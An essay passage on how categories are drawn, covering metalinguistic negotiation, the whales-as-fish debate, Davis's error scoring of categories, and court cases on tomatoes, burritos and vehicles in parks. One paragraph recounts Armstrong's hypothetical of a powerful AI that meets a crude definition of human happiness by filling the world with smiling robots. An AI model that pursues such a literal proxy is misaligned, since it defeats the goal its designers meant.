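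A later essay, *Sticker Shortcut Fallacy*, argues that Alexander noticed a real problem but explained it badly. It objects that people have no agreed way to decide which criminals are typical. Al Capone might come to mind first, but legally he was a tax evader, and the men who founded the United States were guilty of sedition against Britain. On this view, the real fault is using a label to avoid defending a claim. For example, murder is roughly the unlawful killing of one person by another. Executions are lawful where the state carries them out, so someone who calls capital punishment murder is assuming that executions shouldn't be lawful, which is the point in dispute. The essay recommends asking why the classification matters.

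That is good advice, but the objection about typical members goes too far. Rosch and others found that typicality ratings follow a clear pattern, and there is no obvious reason why criminals should be an exception. But Alexander also needs to know which features of a typical murder make it wrong, and the ratings don't show that. One commenter on his essay argued that if people think murder is wrong simply because it is murder, and not because of the harm it does, they commit no fallacy when they condemn an unusual murder just as strongly. Another replied that it would be suspicious if the acts people condemned in this way nearly always happened to be harmful. Someone who condemns murder as such makes their moral judgment depend heavily on where the word's boundary falls, and has to explain why it should fall there.

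### Negotiating about a word

Plunkett and Sundell (2013) argue in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* that many disputes about words are real disagreements and worth having. In one of their examples, two cooks, Oscar and Callie, taste their chili. Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't, although they agree about what it tastes like. Nothing settles in advance how hot a chili has to be to count as spicy. On Plunkett and Sundell's analysis, the cooks have different thresholds in mind, and each cook's claim is true by their own threshold.

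But the cooks also recommend their thresholds to each other by using the word as they do. The outcome matters because cooks who agree that a dish is spicy will usually stop adding spice. Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*, a dispute in which people disagree about how they ought to use a word by using it in competing ways.

Some disputes are about how people already use a word. Suppose a visitor at a party asks what counts as tall in this country, and someone points to a guest and says, "He's tall." Another person might disagree, but the two could settle the matter by finding out how people there talk. That wouldn't settle Oscar and Callie's dispute, because they are deciding what standard to adopt.

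The philosopher Peter Ludlow heard a similar argument on sports radio, about whether a list of the twentieth century's greatest athletes should include the racehorse Secretariat. In Plunkett and Sundell's version, both sides know how fast Secretariat ran and which races he won, but only one side uses "athlete" for animals. They disagree about which meaning suits the list, probably because they disagree about whether a horse deserves that kind of praise.

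Much more depends on the meaning of "torture" than on James's squirrel dispute. Plunkett and Sundell imagine a policy debate in which one speaker defines torture, as the United Nations does, as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to get information or to punish. The other follows a former practice of the US Justice Department and requires pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important bodily function. They disagree about whether waterboarding is torture. James would point out that they are using different definitions, but they would still disagree about which definition to use when deciding how interrogators may treat prisoners.

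New words would not end the dispute over "torture" either. Albert and Barry lose nothing if they give up "sound" and talk about vibrations and hearing. But if the speakers agreed to talk about "torture₁" and "torture₂", they would still have to decide which one the laws against torture forbid, and which one deserves the horror people feel at the word. Yudkowsky's account of disguised queries tends to leave this out because it treats the word as a stand-in for some other question, when part of the question here is who gets to use the word.

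Chalmers had already mentioned torture as a case where words matter, so his view is closer to Plunkett and Sundell's than it may seem. They differ partly in emphasis, because Chalmers thinks that words often don't matter, while Plunkett and Sundell think that negotiations about words are very common. His test also makes these negotiations look emptier than they are, because it asks people to state their disagreement without using *or mentioning* the disputed word. Oscar and Callie can't do this, since they disagree about how to use "spicy".

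Many people would deny that their dispute was about language, as Plunkett and Sundell accept in *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Speaker Error* (2021). In their earlier paper, they replied that ordinary speakers can tell that they disagree but have no reliable sense of how their words convey the disagreement. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A caller who says he is talking about a horse, and not about the word "athlete", is making a claim about his subject, and people are usually better judges of what they are talking about than of how their words convey it. Yudkowsky faces the same problem, because he also thinks that people misunderstand what they are arguing about.

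Other critics question how much the theory explains. Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, accepts that some disputes about values are metalinguistic, but thinks that Plunkett and Sundell get the order of justification backwards when they start from a word's existing social role. The torture case may illustrate this. Someone who calls waterboarding torture would normally point to the suffering it causes, and would say that the law ought to forbid it for that reason, whatever effect the word has on people. Plunkett and Sundell can reply that such views often motivate a negotiation. They compare it to a couple arguing about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy. But if the speakers care most about the underlying view, Yudkowsky's advice to discuss it directly looks better again.

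Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that metalinguistic negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Simple examples support her on both points. They aren't necessary because two people can mean the same thing by "cruel" and still disagree about whether cruelty to animals matters. Nor are they sufficient, since mapmakers can negotiate about whether Missouri is in the Midwest without differing over any value except convenience.

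Amie Thomasson applies the idea much more widely, proposing that apparently deep disputes in metaphysics are often negotiations about words. Knowles (2025), in *Should metaphysics be (re)conceived as metalinguistic negotiation?*, objects that this threatens to turn the philosopher into a kind of political activist. Even if it would, that doesn't show that Thomasson is wrong, and it doesn't affect the arguments about chili and racehorses.

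Plunkett and Sundell's main aim is more limited. Philosophers had often argued that if two people genuinely disagree about what is good, they must mean the same thing by "good". The possibility of metalinguistic negotiation blocks that inference, and Plunkett and Sundell say in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* that they don't need to prove conclusively that any such analysis is true. They have shown that people can disagree in this way, but we need further evidence to tell whether a particular argument is a negotiation.

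One way to test whether people care about the word itself would be to offer both sides a new pair of words. Albert and Barry should be happy to accept "vibrations" and "hearing". The radio callers might be content with one list of great human athletes and another of great animal athletes. If they went on to argue about which list could keep the title "greatest athletes", that would be good evidence that they cared about the word. Plunkett and Sundell would have more trouble explaining people who refused the new words when nothing depended on the old one. People have argued about whether an unheard tree makes a sound, even though no law or prize depends on the answer. Yudkowsky's hub explains this better, but some of them may simply dislike losing an argument.

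How people ought to use a word can also depend on facts about the world. Plunkett and Sundell imagine a chef and a plant biologist who disagree about whether a tomato is a fruit. The chef's use is better suited to cooking, but Plunkett and Sundell think the biologist's use is objectively better in a biology classroom, because the things it covers belong together in nature more than the things a chef calls fruit.

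## Is any way of grouping things as good as any other?

The chef and the biologist each use "fruit" in a way that suits their work, which may suggest that people are free to group things however they like. Scott Alexander defends a version of this idea in *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, arguing that a grouping can be useful or useless to someone, but never false. Zack M. Davis, a programmer who has replied to him in several essays, thinks this overlooks that people use categories to make predictions. Hearing that an animal is a dolphin lets us predict a great deal about it, and some groupings support better predictions than others.

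### King Solomon's whales

Alexander imagines a time traveller who tells King Solomon that whales are not fish. Solomon's word *dag* covers finned creatures that swim in the sea, and *behemah* covers legged creatures that walk on land. The traveller insists that a whale is a behemah because it has tiny hairs and its genes are closer to a cow's than to a herring's. Solomon cares instead about which ministry should be responsible for whale oil. The Ministry of Dag is on the coast and employs sailors, while the Ministry of Behemah is inland and employs hunters on horseback. Solomon could sensibly count whales as dag even after ten years of studying genetics.

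In Alexander's view, there are facts about whether whales have hair, fins or lungs, and it is false that whales are as closely related to herring as bass are. But once we know all this, there is no further fact about whether a whale is a fish. He compares categories to national borders. An official dividing land between two countries can draw a border that makes everyone miserable, but not a false one. Borders also bend for odd reasons, as when Turkey kept a small plot inside a Syrian village because an ancestor of the Ottoman Turks was buried there. A category of "fish" that contained herring, dragonflies and asteroids would be foolish because it would serve nobody's purposes, but Alexander would not call it incorrect.

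Alexander later added a note saying people should still worry about their definitions, since a bad one can cause confusion or help someone deceive. Usually only a few definitions plausibly fit the world, he wrote, and the penalties get worse as we move away from them. So he does not think any grouping is as good as any other. He and Davis disagree about what makes one grouping better and what would justify choosing a worse one.

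The exchange was partly about gender words. Alexander used his argument to defend classifying transgender people by the gender they identify with. Davis explains in *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context* (2020) that he thought such claims needed empirical arguments and that a definition could not make them true.

### Scoring a category

In *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019), Davis accepts that ancient sailors had a good reason to group dolphins with salmon and sharks. Someone who has never seen a dolphin but knows it lives in water can correctly predict that it has fins and a streamlined shape. For Davis, a category is wrong if it captures no statistical pattern in the world, and there may be several such patterns.

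*Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021) gives a way to measure how well a category does this. Suppose someone has to guess a whole number from 1 to 8, and each is equally likely. Her best guess is the average, 4.5. To score it, we take the difference between the guess and the true number, square it, and average the result over all eight numbers:

(3.5² + 2.5² + 1.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5² + 2.5² + 3.5²) ÷ 8 = 5.25

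Davis compares two hints. The first is whether the number is odd or even. If it is even, it is 2, 4, 6 or 8, so her best guess is 5 and the expected squared error is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) ÷ 4 = 5. The error is also 5 if the number is odd. The second hint is whether the number is low (1 to 4) or high (5 to 8). If it is low, her best guess is 2.5 and the error is (2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25) ÷ 4 = 1.25. The error is the same if the number is high.

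Each hint rules out half of the possibilities, so each gives one bit of information. But "low or high" is much more useful for getting close to the right answer, because the numbers in each group are close together.

This result depends on what she wants to know. If the number is how many people have come to a dance class, and she wants to know whether everyone can have a partner, learning whether it is odd or even answers her question, while learning whether it is low or high doesn't help.

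We can score Solomon's categories in the same way. Suppose his subjects deal with 60 fish, 30 land mammals and 10 whales. We give each animal a 1 if it lives in the sea and a 0 if it doesn't, and do the same for whether it breathes air. These are the expected squared errors for someone who knows only which group an animal belongs to:

| Grouping | Does it live in the sea? | Does it breathe air? |
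|---|---|---|
| No groups | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Whales with fish | 0 | 0.086 |
| Whales with land mammals | 0.075 | 0 |

Solomon only needs to know whether to send ships or horses, so he should group whales with fish. Someone who wants to know whether an animal will drown if it gets caught in a net should group them with land mammals. Either grouping is much better than none. But if Solomon grouped the animals by the day of the week on which his subjects first saw them, he probably wouldn't reduce either error by much. Davis's method therefore supports Alexander's verdict on Solomon, but it also shows that Solomon's choice is good because of facts about whales and the sea.

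### A model shaped like a star

Davis's main example is the factory with the bleggs and rubes. In his version, a machine rates how blue and how egg-shaped each object is on separate scales from 0 to 7, and a scanner that is expensive to run can detect vanadium. This makes 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 possible combinations. An engineer could store the probability of each one, but the table would be highly repetitive, because nearly all the objects either are blue and egg-shaped and contain vanadium, or have none of these properties.

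A *naive Bayes model* stores the same information more compactly. It is a probabilistic version of Yudkowsky's hub network, with the category at the centre and the features around it. In Davis's model, 48% of objects are bleggs, 48% are rubes and 4% are something else. For each of these three categories, the model records how often each blueness score, shape score and vanadium reading occurs. This takes 3 + 3 × (8 + 8 + 2) = 57 numbers instead of 128. The difference grows quickly as we add features. With ten features that each have eight possible values, the full table would have more than a billion entries and the naive Bayes model would need 243.

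The model is "naive" because it assumes that features are independent within each category. Under this assumption, once we know that an object is a blegg, its exact shape gives us no further information about its colour.

Suppose the engineer has a black-and-white photograph of an object that scores 7 for egg shape. In Davis's model, a quarter of bleggs have this score, no rubes do, and one in eight of the other objects do. She multiplies each of these by how common the category is:

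- blegg: 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.12
- rube: 0.48 × 0 = 0
- other: 0.04 × 0.125 = 0.005

The chance that the object is a blegg is 0.12 ÷ 0.125, or 96%. Bleggs always score 5, 6 or 7 for blueness, so she can be about 97% sure that the object is very blue, although the photograph doesn't show its colour.

The category is also useful for sending messages. Another machine that hears only "blegg" can predict the object's colour, shape and contents. To score the message, Davis adds up the squared errors for all three features, counting vanadium as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. Before the message, the total is 6.69 for blueness, 6.69 for shape and 0.25 for vanadium, or 13.63. If the machine hears "blegg" or "rube", the total falls to 1. If it hears "other", the total is 10.5, because those objects can have any colour and shape. On average, the error is:

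(0.96 × 1) + (0.04 × 10.5) = 1.38

Davis then draws contorted boundaries around the categories, so that "blegg" also covers some objects that are neither very blue nor very egg-shaped. A machine given these categories still learns something, but its error falls only to 4.12, about three times the error with the natural categories.

Few real categories fit the naive assumption exactly. For example, a robin's volume helps us estimate its mass even when we know it is a robin. Davis chose his factory to fit the model perfectly and says that real data would require an approximation. His figures show that groupings *can* differ in how well they predict, but they don't show how much better or worse any particular English word is than the alternatives.

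### Are dolphins fish?

Whales and dolphins became the standard example in this debate because they resemble fish in some ways and land mammals in others.

| Feature | Trout | Dolphin | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in water | yes | yes | no |
| Has fins and a streamlined body | yes | yes | no |
| Breathes air | no | yes | yes |
| Is warm-blooded | no | yes | yes |
| Suckles its young | no | yes | yes |

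Dolphins cluster with trout on the first two features and with horses on the other three. Davis thinks both clusters are real. They lie in different *subspaces* of thingspace, so which one we find depends on which dimensions we look at. We can't decide which cluster matters more by counting the rows of this table, because anyone could add more rows about swimming or breathing.

*Are Whales Fish?*, by the philosopher John Dupré, argues that science doesn't settle whether whales are fish because "fish" is not a scientific term. Biologists divide what most people call fish into jawless, cartilaginous and bony fishes, and Dupré sees little or no biological reason for a category that contains just these groups. Scientific-sounding definitions based on cold blood or gills don't work well either. Some species of tuna keep their bodies as much as 20 degrees warmer than the water around them, and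 one lungfish gets only a tenth of its oxygen through its gills. The word "whale" has similar problems, since dolphins are more closely related to toothed whales than toothed whales are to baleen whales, but people usually consider dolphins too small to call whales.

Dupré thinks that whales used to be fish and no longer are, only because educated speakers have stopped calling them fish. He believes they stopped for a bad reason, since they thought scientists had discovered what fish are. Whales are mammals, but he doesn't see why that should prevent them from being fish. We could teach children that whales are "mammalian fish", and they would still learn that whales are warm-blooded and suckle their young.

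In 2021 Nate Soares, the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned this kind of argument into a dilemma, which Davis quotes in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* (2021). If we define fish by ancestry, as all descendants of the last common ancestor of the things that are clearly fish, then dolphins are fish, but so are frogs, birds and people. If we instead define fish by the features people ordinarily notice, then fish are creatures that swim, and dolphins are fish again.

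Soares later said that he had been partly joking and largely agreed with Davis's objections. But the dilemma is still a useful test of the view that ancestry shows dolphins aren't fish. As a reader pointed out under Davis's reply, sharks are more distantly related to trout than dolphins are. If we start with a list of salmon, guppies, sharks, dolphins and trout, and remove the most distant relatives of trout first, we have to remove the sharks before the dolphins.

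In *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021), Davis answers the dilemma by rejecting the assumption that a category based on ancestry has to include every descendant. Biologists call a group *paraphyletic* if it contains a common ancestor and only some of its descendants. "Reptile" usually leaves out birds and "monkey" leaves out apes, although birds descend from reptiles and apes from monkeys. Such categories make sense when the excluded branch has changed a great deal. Land vertebrates adapted to land in many ways, so it is useful to have a word, "fish", for their relatives that didn't. Dolphins belong to the branch that changed, and they still breathe air although their ancestors returned to the water.

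He also argues that categories based on ancestry usually support more predictions than those based on habitat. An animal's genes affect nearly everything about it, so close relatives tend to be alike even in ways that nobody has checked. Living in water makes animals alike mainly in ways that help them swim. For example, someone who learns that dolphins are mammals can predict that they are warm-blooded and make milk, neither of which has much to do with living in water. If she is told only that they are fish, she may expect them to lay eggs, as about 97% of known fish species do.

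This is a good argument for having the word "mammal", but a weaker one against counting dolphins as fish, because speakers can use both "mammal" and a sense of "fish" that includes dolphins. Some of Davis's evidence is about a narrower category than the one in dispute. For example, he is confident that all members of a dolphin species have the same number of bones, even though he couldn't find out the number. That shows that knowing an animal's species is useful, which neither Dupré nor Soares would deny.

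Soares's supporters could reply that they can call dolphins "fish" and still make the same predictions about them. Davis answers a similar objection with an example in which things have three measurements and fall into two clusters, one centred on (1, 2, 3) and the other on (2, 4, 6). Suppose somebody calls everything in both clusters a "Foo". If she knows only that something is a Foo, and the clusters are equally common, her best guesses for the second and third measurements are 3 and 4.5, which are wrong for both clusters. If she sees that the first measurement is 2 and correctly predicts 4 and 6, she must still be distinguishing between the clusters in her mind, even though she uses the same word for both.

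A person who calls dolphins fish can still predict that they breathe air, because she also has the narrower concept of a dolphin. The broader word makes predictions less reliable for a listener who hears only "fish". This effect is small if most of the fish the listener hears about are herring, and it disappears if the speaker says "dolphin".

Davis also disputes the claim that people separated whales from fish only because they had learned about evolution. Aristotle listed birds, fishes and cetaceans as three separate kinds in the fourth century BCE. German speakers were calling bats a kind of mouse around the tenth century, although bats fly like birds. These examples show that people can distinguish whales from fish and bats from birds without a theory of descent. But Aristotle was a naturalist who studied animals closely, so we can't infer from his classification what Greek sailors called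 a dolphin.

### Choosing a category for profit or kindness

Davis and Alexander disagree most clearly about choosing a category for reasons unrelated to prediction. Alexander thinks a slightly awkward category can be worth having if its unusual boundary would spare people serious suffering. Davis thinks people who reason this way often don't notice that they are making a word less informative, and sometimes don't notice that they are deceiving others.

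Davis imagines that the engineer who programs the sorting machine also owns part of the company that supplies the objects. The factory pays $2 for each object the machine labels a blegg and $1 for each rube. With the natural categories, the supplier earns an average of $1.44 per object. With the contorted ones, his figures imply that it earns about $1.56. The engineer can say she has merely chosen a different definition of "blegg", but the factory is paying extra because it expects vanadium.

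This is clearly deceptive, since the factory doesn't know about the new definition. Davis's argument is less convincing when everyone knows about it. In another of his examples, a seller delivers 40 gold bars and 40 silver bars, but the receipt lists 60 gold and 20 silver, because the seller uses "gold" to include silver bars with odd serial numbers, and the buyer knows this. Davis points out that the receipt gives her exactly as much information as one from a seller who is known to lie about a third of the bars he calls gold. That is true, and it shows that the new definition has made "gold" a less useful word. But this buyer has no false beliefs about the delivery, so it is hard to see how the definition has deceived her.

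Well-meant changes can make words less useful too. Davis imagines a boss who promotes a factory worker to "Vice President of Sorting" with the same duties and the same hourly wage. Suppose that two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and the other third have high pay and an impressive title. At first, everyone with an impressive title is well paid. If many companies then copy this boss, and half of the badly paid workers get impressive titles, only half of the people with impressive titles are well paid. In the units of information theory, the information a title gives about pay has fallen from 0.92 bits to 0.25.

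The first few workers with new titles may benefit, because other employers still expect a vice president to have managed people. As the titles spread, that advantage disappears. Davis makes a similar point about a man who wants to be funny and redefines "funny" to include his own jokes. Changing the definition doesn't make him funny in the original sense, which is what he wanted, and it may make him less likely to practise.

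Davis accepts that calling a poor meat substitute "meat" might be the right thing to do if it led people to eat fewer animals and prevented a great deal of suffering. But the word would still become less informative. Alexander accepts much the same thing in his note about worsening penalties. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how large the harms and benefits are in particular cases, and calculating squared errors can't settle that because it doesn't measure suffering.

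### Agreeing on a word

Another objection to Davis is that words help people coordinate as well as predict. A category that fits the world slightly less well may be better if everyone can apply it the same way.

Suppose two librarians keep long novels in a separate room. One shelves the books and the other fetches them. Readers care about how long a book takes to read. If each librarian judges this correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 82% of the books. They could instead count a novel as long if it has more than 500 pages. This rule might match the reading time for only 80% of books, but the librarians would almost always agree, so the one fetching a book would know which room to look in.

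Both sides accept that it matters whether people use words in the same way. Alexander thinks biologists' practice of classifying animals by ancestry is somewhat arbitrary, but worth keeping because it lets everyone use words in the same way. Davis argues that a definition works best if it gives people a simple test, even when most of the word's usefulness comes from features that aren't part of the test. For example, people can agree more easily on whether an animal has gills than on whether it is, on the whole, more like a trout than a horse.

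Davis can also treat the librarians' rule as a prediction. "Long novel" may be a worse guide to reading time, but it is an excellent guide to where the first librarian put the book. This reply works once the librarians have adopted a rule, but it doesn't help them choose between a limit of 500 pages and one of 510, because either limit would predict where the books are if they followed it.

Something similar is true of national borders. Davis objects to Alexander's comparison because nobody uses a country as a model to infer a place's longitude from its latitude. But we can infer a good deal about a town's laws, its currency and the language on its road signs from the country it is in. Governments created many of these regularities by drawing a border and then acting on it. Solomon's classification of whales likewise determines which ministry collects the whale oil, though it has no effect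 on whether whales have lungs.

### Which features and which things?

Davis accepts that the squared errors depend on which features we measure and how much weight we give each. If the factory doesn't care about colour, he drops blueness from the calculation. The error then starts at 6.94 and falls to 0.69 with the natural categories and 1.81 with the contorted ones. The natural categories still do better, but he could have chosen features that made them do worse.

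"Poison" is a real category that looks contorted or natural depending on which features we consider. A chemist who had never heard of human beings would see no reason to group cyanide with hemlock. The two belong together because of what they do to people, and the list would be different for dogs, which chocolate can kill. Davis says that our values can determine which features we should look at, but that once we have chosen them, the facts determine which groupings predict them well. This division is reasonable, although Davis concedes a lot to Alexander by making it. Solomon and the time traveller chose different features, and Davis's arithmetic doesn't show that either of them chose wrongly.

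Clusters also depend on which things exist. In *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace*, Stuart Armstrong imagines that someone uses genetic engineering to fill the world with "panguens", animals that live in cold places, waddle on land and swim well. Most are mammals, some lay eggs, and all can breed with penguins. Some differ from penguins in only a few anatomical details. Penguins, though unchanged themselves, would then seem to belong in a tight cluster with the panguens, and at most a pedant would call them bird-like panguens.

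A reader replied that penguins are birds because they descend from birds, and that adding new animals can't change this. On this view, the panguens would be hybrids of penguins and mammals. The reply works well for species, but it relies on ancestry rather than similarity, so it gives up the claim that "bird" just names a cluster. It also doesn't work for chairs or games, which have no ancestors in this sense.

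Armstrong was thinking about a powerful AI that had to make people happy. If its designers had defined happy humans as smiling bipeds with certain hormones, it might fill the world with toy robots that fitted the description. The definition picks out roughly the right things today because nothing like those robots exists. A category that predicts well for the things people have met so far can therefore predict badly for things somebody might make.

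Other critics consider the geometry needless formalism. They say that nobody has constructed a thingspace even for robins, and that Yudkowsky draws only qualitative conclusions from it. This is a fair description of Yudkowsky's essays, and people knew that dolphins resemble both trout and horses before anyone mentioned subspaces. Davis's calculations do add something, because they show how two hints with the same amount of information can differ greatly in usefulness. But he has not done such a calculation for "fish", and it is unclear how he would choose the features. He acknowledges in *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* that using a space of features assumes someone has already chosen them, and he now puts more weight on the causes that make features occur together.

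## How do courts, scientists and doctors draw a line through a cluster?

Courts, scientific bodies and doctors often have to decide whether something belongs to a category, even when it is at the edge of the cluster. In conversation, people can say that a tomato is sort of a fruit, and a chef and a botanist can use the word "fruit" differently without causing any trouble. But a customs officer may have to decide whether tomatoes count as fruit to know whether to charge the importer.

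### Hard lines and dimmer switches

The law can make borderline cases easier to decide by stipulating a definition. In The MIT Press Reader's *How We Sort the World*, the psychologist Gregory Murphy gives the example of peanut butter, which legally has to contain a certain amount of peanut. In the United States the figure is 90%. Manufacturers can check their recipes against it before they print labels, and they all have to meet the same standard. But a spread with 89% peanuts fails, even if nobody can taste the difference. Murphy notes that people often don't know or follow such rules in everyday life, so there are at least two categories, the official one and the one most people use.

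A stipulated definition can also separate a thing from the things it most resembles. The Library of Congress' *As a Matter of Law, Is a Taco a Sandwich?* (2024) describes a dispute over Martinelli's sparkling apple juice, which Washington State taxed as a soda. The company argued that its drink was more like juice, partly because it contained no syrup. But the statute covered any non-alcoholic drink containing carbon dioxide, so the company lost without the court having to decide what the drink was most like.

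Much of the harm near a line comes from the large difference in consequences between its two sides. Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, compares a better kind of law to a dimmer switch, which changes the light gradually as the knob turns. Suppose drivers pay $100 for going over 50 miles per hour, but the limit should be 51. A driver doing 50.5 pays $100 too much. If the fine instead rose by $5 for each mile per hour over the limit, nobody would pay more than $5 too much. When the penalty is gradual, a slightly misplaced line produces only a slightly wrong result (*Line Drawing in the Dark*, 2021).

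This works for speed because speed has a single scale. *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality* (2021) argues that borderline cases generally can't be ranked by how far they belong to a category, and that courts therefore treat a thing either as a member or as a non-member. An invented example shows how ranking can fail. Suppose three criteria count towards being a sandwich, and three foods rank on them as follows:

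| Rank | Bread-like casing | Holds its filling in | Easy to eat with one hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Hot dog | Calzone | Burrito |
| Second | Calzone | Burrito | Hot dog |
| Third | Burrito | Hot dog | Calzone |

The hot dog beats the calzone on two of the three criteria, the calzone beats the burrito on two, and the burrito beats the hot dog on two. So we can't work out which food is most like a sandwich by counting criteria. A court could rank the foods by giving the criteria different weights, but the parties would then argue about the weights.

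### Tomatoes at the port of New York

In 1886 importers named Nix brought tomatoes from the West Indies to New York. The Tariff Act of 1883 put a 10% duty on vegetables but none on fruit. Edward Hedden, the collector of the port, charged the duty, and the importers sued to get their money back. The US Supreme Court ruled against them in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893). Cabinet magazine reprinted Justice Horace Gray's opinion as *It's a Vegetable, Goddamn It!* (2006).

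Gray first asked whether "fruit" and "vegetables" had a special meaning in trade. Two witnesses with thirty years in the business said they didn't, so he gave the words their ordinary meaning. He held that judges already know the ordinary meanings of words and can use dictionaries only to help their memory and understanding. The dictionaries defined fruit as the part of a plant that contains the seeds, but Gray did not think this showed that tomatoes were fruit *as distinguished from vegetables* in common speech.

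He wrote that tomatoes are botanically the fruit of a vine, as are cucumbers, squashes, beans and peas. But people call all of these vegetables, grow them in kitchen gardens, and eat them with the main part of dinner, not as dessert like most fruit. He added that the Court had already refused to class beans as seeds, although botanists would.

The comparison with cucumbers and peas is the best part of the argument, because if having seeds made something a fruit under the tariff, importers could have brought in many ordinary vegetables duty-free. The act also listed vegetables under the heading "Provisions", which is a reason to prefer culinary categories to botanical ones. Gray compared the tomato with clear examples of each category, much as in a prototype or exemplar model. The result also fits Rosch and Mervis's findings, where the tomato ranks low among fruits.

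However, Gray cited no evidence of how shoppers talked. One of the witnesses had even said that the trade used "fruit" only for plants or parts of plants that contain seeds. Tomatoes contain seeds, but this doesn't settle the case for the importers, because the trade may not have called everything with seeds a fruit.

### Two courts and a burrito

PR Restaurants ran a Panera Bread café in a shopping centre in Shrewsbury, Massachusetts. Its lease prevented the landlord from letting space to another restaurant likely to make more than 10% of its sales from sandwiches. In 2006 the landlord signed a lease for a branch of Qdoba, which sells burritos, tacos and quesadillas, and PR asked a court to stop the Qdoba from opening.

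Judge Jeffrey Locke refused. The lease didn't define "sandwiches", but he thought the word unambiguous and turned to a dictionary, which described two thin pieces of bread with a thin layer of something between them. A burrito usually has a single tortilla, and he thought common sense also excluded it. He held it against PR that the company had written the clause, knew there were Mexican restaurants nearby, and had never told the landlord it wanted burritos covered. A reader posted Locke's opinion under Thorn's *Is plagiarism the sincerest form of flattery?* (2006), a post on a food writer's blog.

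According to Above the Law (2024), Justice Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner praised the court for following the dictionary. But the dictionary definition is a poor guide to what people call sandwiches. Judge Richard Posner pointed out in a review of their book that a club sandwich has more than two slices of bread and an open sandwich has only one. *Constructing the Sandwich* (2019) also disputes Locke's view that the word was unambiguous. Locke's point about who wrote the clause is more persuasive, because it would apply even if burritos were a borderline case. PR could easily have added "burritos" to the lease, and the landlord had no reason to guess that they should be included.

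The Indiana case concerned land in Fort Wayne owned by a developer named Quintana. Quintana had agreed with the local plan commission and a homeowners' association to allow only a "sandwich bar-style" restaurant there, selling made-to-order sandwiches. The agreement gave Subway as an example and excluded McDonald's, Arby's and Wendy's. It also prohibited outdoor seating, drive-through service and alcohol. Quintana later wanted to let a taco restaurant open, and the commission rejected an amendment that would have named the restaurant in the agreement.

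In May 2024 Judge Craig Bobay upheld the commission's decision but ruled that Quintana hadn't needed the amendment. According to the Library of Congress, he agreed that tacos and burritos are "Mexican-style sandwiches" and noted that nothing in the agreement limited the restaurant to American sandwiches. He would also have allowed Greek gyros, Indian naan wraps and Vietnamese banh mi, if the restaurants met the other conditions.

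The rulings give opposite answers about burritos, but they contradict each other less than they seem to. The Indiana agreement excluded Arby's, which is known for its roast beef sandwiches, so its signatories evidently cared more about the kind of restaurant than the shape of the food. A taco counter without a drive-through was close to what they had allowed. In Massachusetts, the underlying question was about competition. Locke noted that Panera and Qdoba were in the same "fast-casual" market, which favours PR if the clause was meant to keep rivals away. But a landlord also needs to know which tenants it can accept, and it could hardly have worked that out from a purpose broader than the words it had signed.

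### Vehicles in the park

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but Hart asked whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He thought that people could not communicate with general words unless each word had a *core* of standard cases that nobody doubts. The core is surrounded by a *penumbra* of debatable cases, which have some features of the standard case and lack others. Lawyers have argued for decades about how far a rule's purpose should affect what its words cover.

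Hart argued that logic can't settle a case in the penumbra. A judge can use logic to work out what follows if roller skates are vehicles, but not whether they are. The judge has to take responsibility for deciding, and a good decision depends on what the law ought to achieve. Hart criticised judges who avoid this choice by picking a few features of the standard case and treating them as necessary and sufficient conditions. For example, a judge might decide that a vehicle is anything that normally travels on land, can carry a person and can propel itself. This would ban a child's electric car from the park and allow bicycles, whether or not that made sense.

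Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart was answering the American legal realists, some of whom thought legal rules settle very little. Hart believed they had spent too much time on difficult appeals. People rarely go to court over whether an ordinary car is a vehicle, so a scholar who reads only court cases will see far more of the penumbra than the core.

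The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. In his example, local patriots want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, and people who think it ugly object that the rule forbids vehicles. Fuller asked whether this truck was in Hart's core or his penumbra. He thought we can tell at once that the rule excludes a noisy car only because any purpose we can think of for the rule, such as keeping the park quiet or protecting people on foot, would exclude it.

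Fuller also imagined a law that fines people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who settled down with a blanket and pillow but hadn't yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger was asleep, yet Fuller suggests that a judge could fine the other man and free the passenger while remaining faithful to the law.

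The passenger is a good example for Fuller, because fining him would do nothing to keep the benches free. The man with the blanket is a harder case, because a "no sleeping" sign doesn't warn him that lying awake is an offence, and giving such warnings is much of the point of written rules. Hart accepted that in criminal cases it might be fairer to use the meaning an ordinary person would think of first, though he regarded that choice as a social policy too.

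A rule's purpose can also have a penumbra of unclear cases. If the park rule is about noise, bicycles are fine, but if it is about safety, they may not be. A judge who doesn't know which purpose the council had in mind, or how much danger it was willing to accept, still has to decide what the rule covers. Most legal theorists appear to side with Hart, according to the website Jotwell's review of Schauer's article, although the reviewer ended up agreeing with Fuller.

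### What do people think a vehicle is?

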